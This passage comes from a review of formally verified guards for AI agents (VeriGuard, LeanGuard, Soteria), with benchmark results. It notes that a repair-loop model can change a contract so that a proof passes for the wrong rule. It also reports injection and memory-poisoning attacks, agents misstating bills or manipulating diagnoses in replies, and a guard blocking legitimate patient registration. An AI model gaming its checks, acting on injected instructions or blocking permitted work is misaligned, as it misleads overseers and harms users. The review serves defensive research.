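def allow_refund(amount, approved):
    if amount > 500:
        return approved
    return True
```

Tests with refunds of $100 and $900 would pass, but the verifier treats the amount as unknown and looks for any value that breaks the contract. It finds $500, where the function skips the `if` and returns True even without approval. The model receives this counterexample and changes `>` to `>=`. When the verifier runs again, it proves that the function meets the contract for every amount.

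A function that always returned False would satisfy this contract, so a good contract also has to state what the function must allow, such as every refund below $500. VeriGuard prompts the model to cover both allowed and denied cases.

Before the proof, VeriGuard has a model list ambiguities in the policy for the user to resolve. If no user is available, the model picks the most plausible readings. VeriGuard then generates ordinary tests and has the model repair the function until it passes them.

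After a failed proof, the model in the repair loop may change either the function or the contract. Sometimes the contract is wrong, but in the refund example the model could make the error disappear by changing "500 or more" to "more than 500" in the contract. The proof would then succeed for a rule the shop never made. The loop ends after a fixed number of attempts, and *VeriGuard* doesn't explain what happens to a function that still has no proof by then.

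A successful proof shows that the function satisfies its contract for every input that meets the preconditions. It assumes that the contract matches the policy, which the developers expect the user to check by hand, and that the language model fills in the function's arguments correctly at run time.

VeriGuard did well on the two benchmarks that Xiang and colleagues built for GuardAgent. The table also includes Luo and colleagues' results for AGrail and for GPT-4o given only a prompt with no worked example.

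| Guard | Model | Hospital cases | Web cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | GPT-4 | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Prompt only | GPT-4o | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| AGrail | GPT-4o | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| VeriGuard | GPT-4o | 100% | 95.1% |
| VeriGuard | GPT-4.1 | 100% | 96.2% |
| VeriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97.2% |

On the web cases, VeriGuard missed at most 1% of the forbidden actions, but between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. VeriGuard with GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-4o with only a prompt. A proof about the function doesn't help identify which rule applies to an action.

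The developers also tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, where attackers tamper with the user's prompt, the tools' results or the agent's memory, or plant a hidden trigger in its planning. Between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded without a defense, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. A language model that received the same information and simply judged compliance also stopped every attack, but VeriGuard interfered less with ordinary work. Agents completed between 57% and 85% of their tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40% to 68% with the judging model.

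The proof seems to have had little to do with the attack results. In an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the developers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time. Writing the policy function cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the next stages cut it to zero before the verifier ran. These results aren't evidence that the proof is valuable, but it may still be, since a verifier can find rare errors, like the one at $500, that a benchmark never triggers.

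How the software responded to a verdict made a larger difference. When it only told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, but almost none did when it also blocked the offending tool call. The proof covers the function's answer, not whether the rest of the software acts on it.

### LeanGuard and the admission theorem

In VeriGuard, every new policy function needs its own proof. Sankar and colleagues instead prove a result that covers every policy LeanGuard can express. They write the policies in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so their theorems apply to the same code that runs.

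A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules. Permits authorize a type of action, requirements add conditions, and forbids rule an action out. The decision on a proposed call follows this formula:

`allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree`

The letters p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call, and ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". At least one permit and every requirement must hold, and no forbid may hold. ErrorFree is false if the data for any relevant rule is missing or malformed.

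Suppose an airline's agent wants to cancel a reservation. The policy's single permit holds because it covers the airline's tools. One requirement is that the agent has already looked up this reservation. If it hasn't, that requirement is false, so the whole formula is false and LeanGuard denies the call.

Requirements like this one depend on earlier events, and LeanGuard has three operators for them. *Previous* holds if a statement was true at the preceding event, and *once* holds if it was true at some earlier event. *Since* holds if one statement has stayed true from the time another was true. A rule can restrict these operators to events that concern the same reservation, so looking up a different reservation doesn't count.

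These formulas are defined both by the program that evaluates them while the agent works and by a mathematical definition based on LeanLTL, a library for temporal logic. Sankar and colleagues proved that the two definitions agree for every formula and every history. To connect the definitions, they read the history from the newest event to the oldest. In this order, "previous" becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until", so the existing definitions for statements about the future apply.

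Chen and colleagues, for example, define "until" differently from the standard. If the program used one definition and the specification used the other, a proof of this kind would fail, exposing the mismatch.

The main theorem extends the result to the whole decision. For every policy and situation, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the situation satisfies the admission formula under the mathematical definition. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual calls. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

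An agent can't cause any change that the Lean policy denies, provided that the program that gathers the facts reports the true state of the environment and every call that could cause such a change passes through LeanGuard.

This guarantee applies to the Lean policy, which a model drafted and people corrected, not to the airline's own document. Two of the 45 rules for τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, are stricter than the written policies, but the theorem covers them just as it covers the other 43. In the tests, LeanGuard stopped 164 calls that broke no rules other than these two.

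For DTap, a benchmark of attacks, Sankar and colleagues also proved that their policy's rules together admit a call only if it uses a reviewed tool, has a valid grant for each of its effects and, where it needs approval, carries an unused confirmation. An organization can compare a theorem like this with what it wants more easily than it can compare a long list of rules.

### What LeanGuard's theorem left open

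On τ²-bench, five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks. Without a guard, they carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they carried out none. Sankar and colleagues point out that the design guarantees this result, since LeanGuard runs only the calls it admits. Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason. When LeanGuard told the agent which rule it had broken, success was 70.9%, and this smaller drop could be due to chance.

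The largest of the five models also judged the runs against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without a guard and still flagged 5.6% with LeanGuard, or 6.5% when refusals came with reasons. Of the 182 flagged calls in the guarded runs, 69 concerned behavior for which the Lean policy has no rule, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. (The written policy doesn't regulate all of this behavior either.)

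The theorem also places no limit on how much legitimate work LeanGuard blocks, so a policy that denied every call would satisfy it. In the read-only test on DTap, LeanGuard cut successful direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also prevented most ordinary work. About half of the lost tasks were medical cases in which LeanGuard refused to let the agent register the patient.

In 289 DTap runs, an attack succeeded despite LeanGuard. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in these runs, and no call at all in 158 of them. The agent did the harm in its reply, for example by misstating a bill, misrepresenting company policy or manipulating a diagnosis. None of these runs contradicts the theorem, which covers only tool calls.

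Lean can also look for a corrected version of a refused call and prove that the policy would allow it. Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded refusals. Lean found corrections for 88 of the 252 refusals where the problem was a wrong value in the call, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the original payment method.

The proof shows that the policy allows the corrected call, but not that the customer wants it. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. LeanGuard doesn't yet run this search during live conversations, so nobody knows how much it would help.

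### Soteria and the whole plan

LeanGuard checks each call when the agent proposes it. Soteria also checks a language model's whole plan before the agent makes its first call. The plan is a diagram of states and steps, and the verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through it has three properties. This resembles model checking, but Dafny uses formulas that cover many cases at once instead of checking the states one by one.

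*Soteria* illustrates the checks with a plan for canceling a flight reservation, shown here in simplified form:

```
look up the reservation
hours = time since booking
if hours <= 24:  cancel the reservation and finish
otherwise:       refuse and finish
```

The airline's policy also requires the agent to verify, before canceling, that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny checks the following:

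- **Tool contracts.** Each tool has a contract that states what its inputs must satisfy and what it returns. Whenever the plan reaches a call, the inputs must meet the tool's conditions.
- **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. Here the two branches cover every booking. If the second branch applied only after 30 hours, a booking made 27 hours ago would have no next step. Dafny also rejects plans that contain a step no path can reach.
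- **Policy compliance.** Every complete path must satisfy every rule. For this purpose, Dafny tracks an imaginary log of the calls along each path.

The plan passes the progress check but fails on policy compliance, because on the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains no check for flown flights before the cancellation. Soteria reports the broken rule to the model, which revises the plan. In the main experiments, the model could revise a plan up to eight times.

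Checking a plan in advance helps enforce required actions as well as prohibitions. One rule in the experiments requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can block a forbidden call but can't make the agent perform a required one. Dafny can reject any plan that might end without the read.

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If a step in the plan relies on a language model's judgment, the proof also assumes that the answer meets its stated conditions, and software checks this when the step runs. Soteria rejects plans with loops because its method can't handle them.

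A larger limitation is that the proof concerns the plan, while the agent remains free to depart from it. The agent receives the plan as a list of remaining steps and can still call other tools. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan, Soteria uses the best partly verified one. For both reasons, a fixed program checks every call at run time and blocks those that would break a rule. (A stricter mode accepts only fully verified plans and lets the agent take only the steps in them.)

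The developers measured each part's contribution on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, counting a task as a success if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan or guard | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
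| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same, with the run-time check | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification removed only three violations with each model. Reusable parts made plans much easier to verify. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with them, compared with 38 of 60 without. But violations remained common until the developers added the run-time check, which evaluates the trace with ordinary code, not a proof. They didn't test that check without a verified plan, so it isn't clear how much of the final success rate depends on Dafny.

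Soteria had no violations with any of four models across 207 tasks from three benchmarks. As with LeanGuard, this result was largely guaranteed, because the developers counted violations using the same 98 rules that the run-time check enforces. A model drafted the rules and people reviewed them. While auditing the results, people also corrected some rules and added others.

The success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria reached 88.0% on the airline tasks and 90.4% on the retail tasks. The best of the four alternatives, which included the unguarded agent, reached 56.0% and 46.5%. On Toolathlon, a set of long file and document tasks, Soteria reached 18.6% and the best alternative 11.6%. But the unguarded agent completed more of those tasks, at 30.2%, if violations don't count against a run. Soteria also raised the cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, because the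 model writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

The advantage was much smaller in a repeated test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks. Over five runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% with at most three revisions per plan, while AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules at run time without a plan, averaged 48.0%. The margins of error overlap.

### The four steps in each system

The table shows who or what carries out each of the four steps. "Model" means a language model or another trained model, and "proof" means that a verifier has checked the code or plan in advance.

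| System | Extraction | Grounding | Evaluation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | model | model | fixed program, called by code that a model writes | fixed program, called by code that a model writes |
| ShieldAgent | model, with optional review by a person | model | code that a model writes | fixed program with learned weights |
| VeriGuard | model, with review by a person | model | proof, for code that a model writes | proof, for the same code |
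| LeanGuard | model and person | fixed program (a model for consent in the τ²-bench tests) | fixed program with proof | fixed program with proof |
| Soteria | model and person | fixed program | proof for the plan, fixed program for each call | fixed program |
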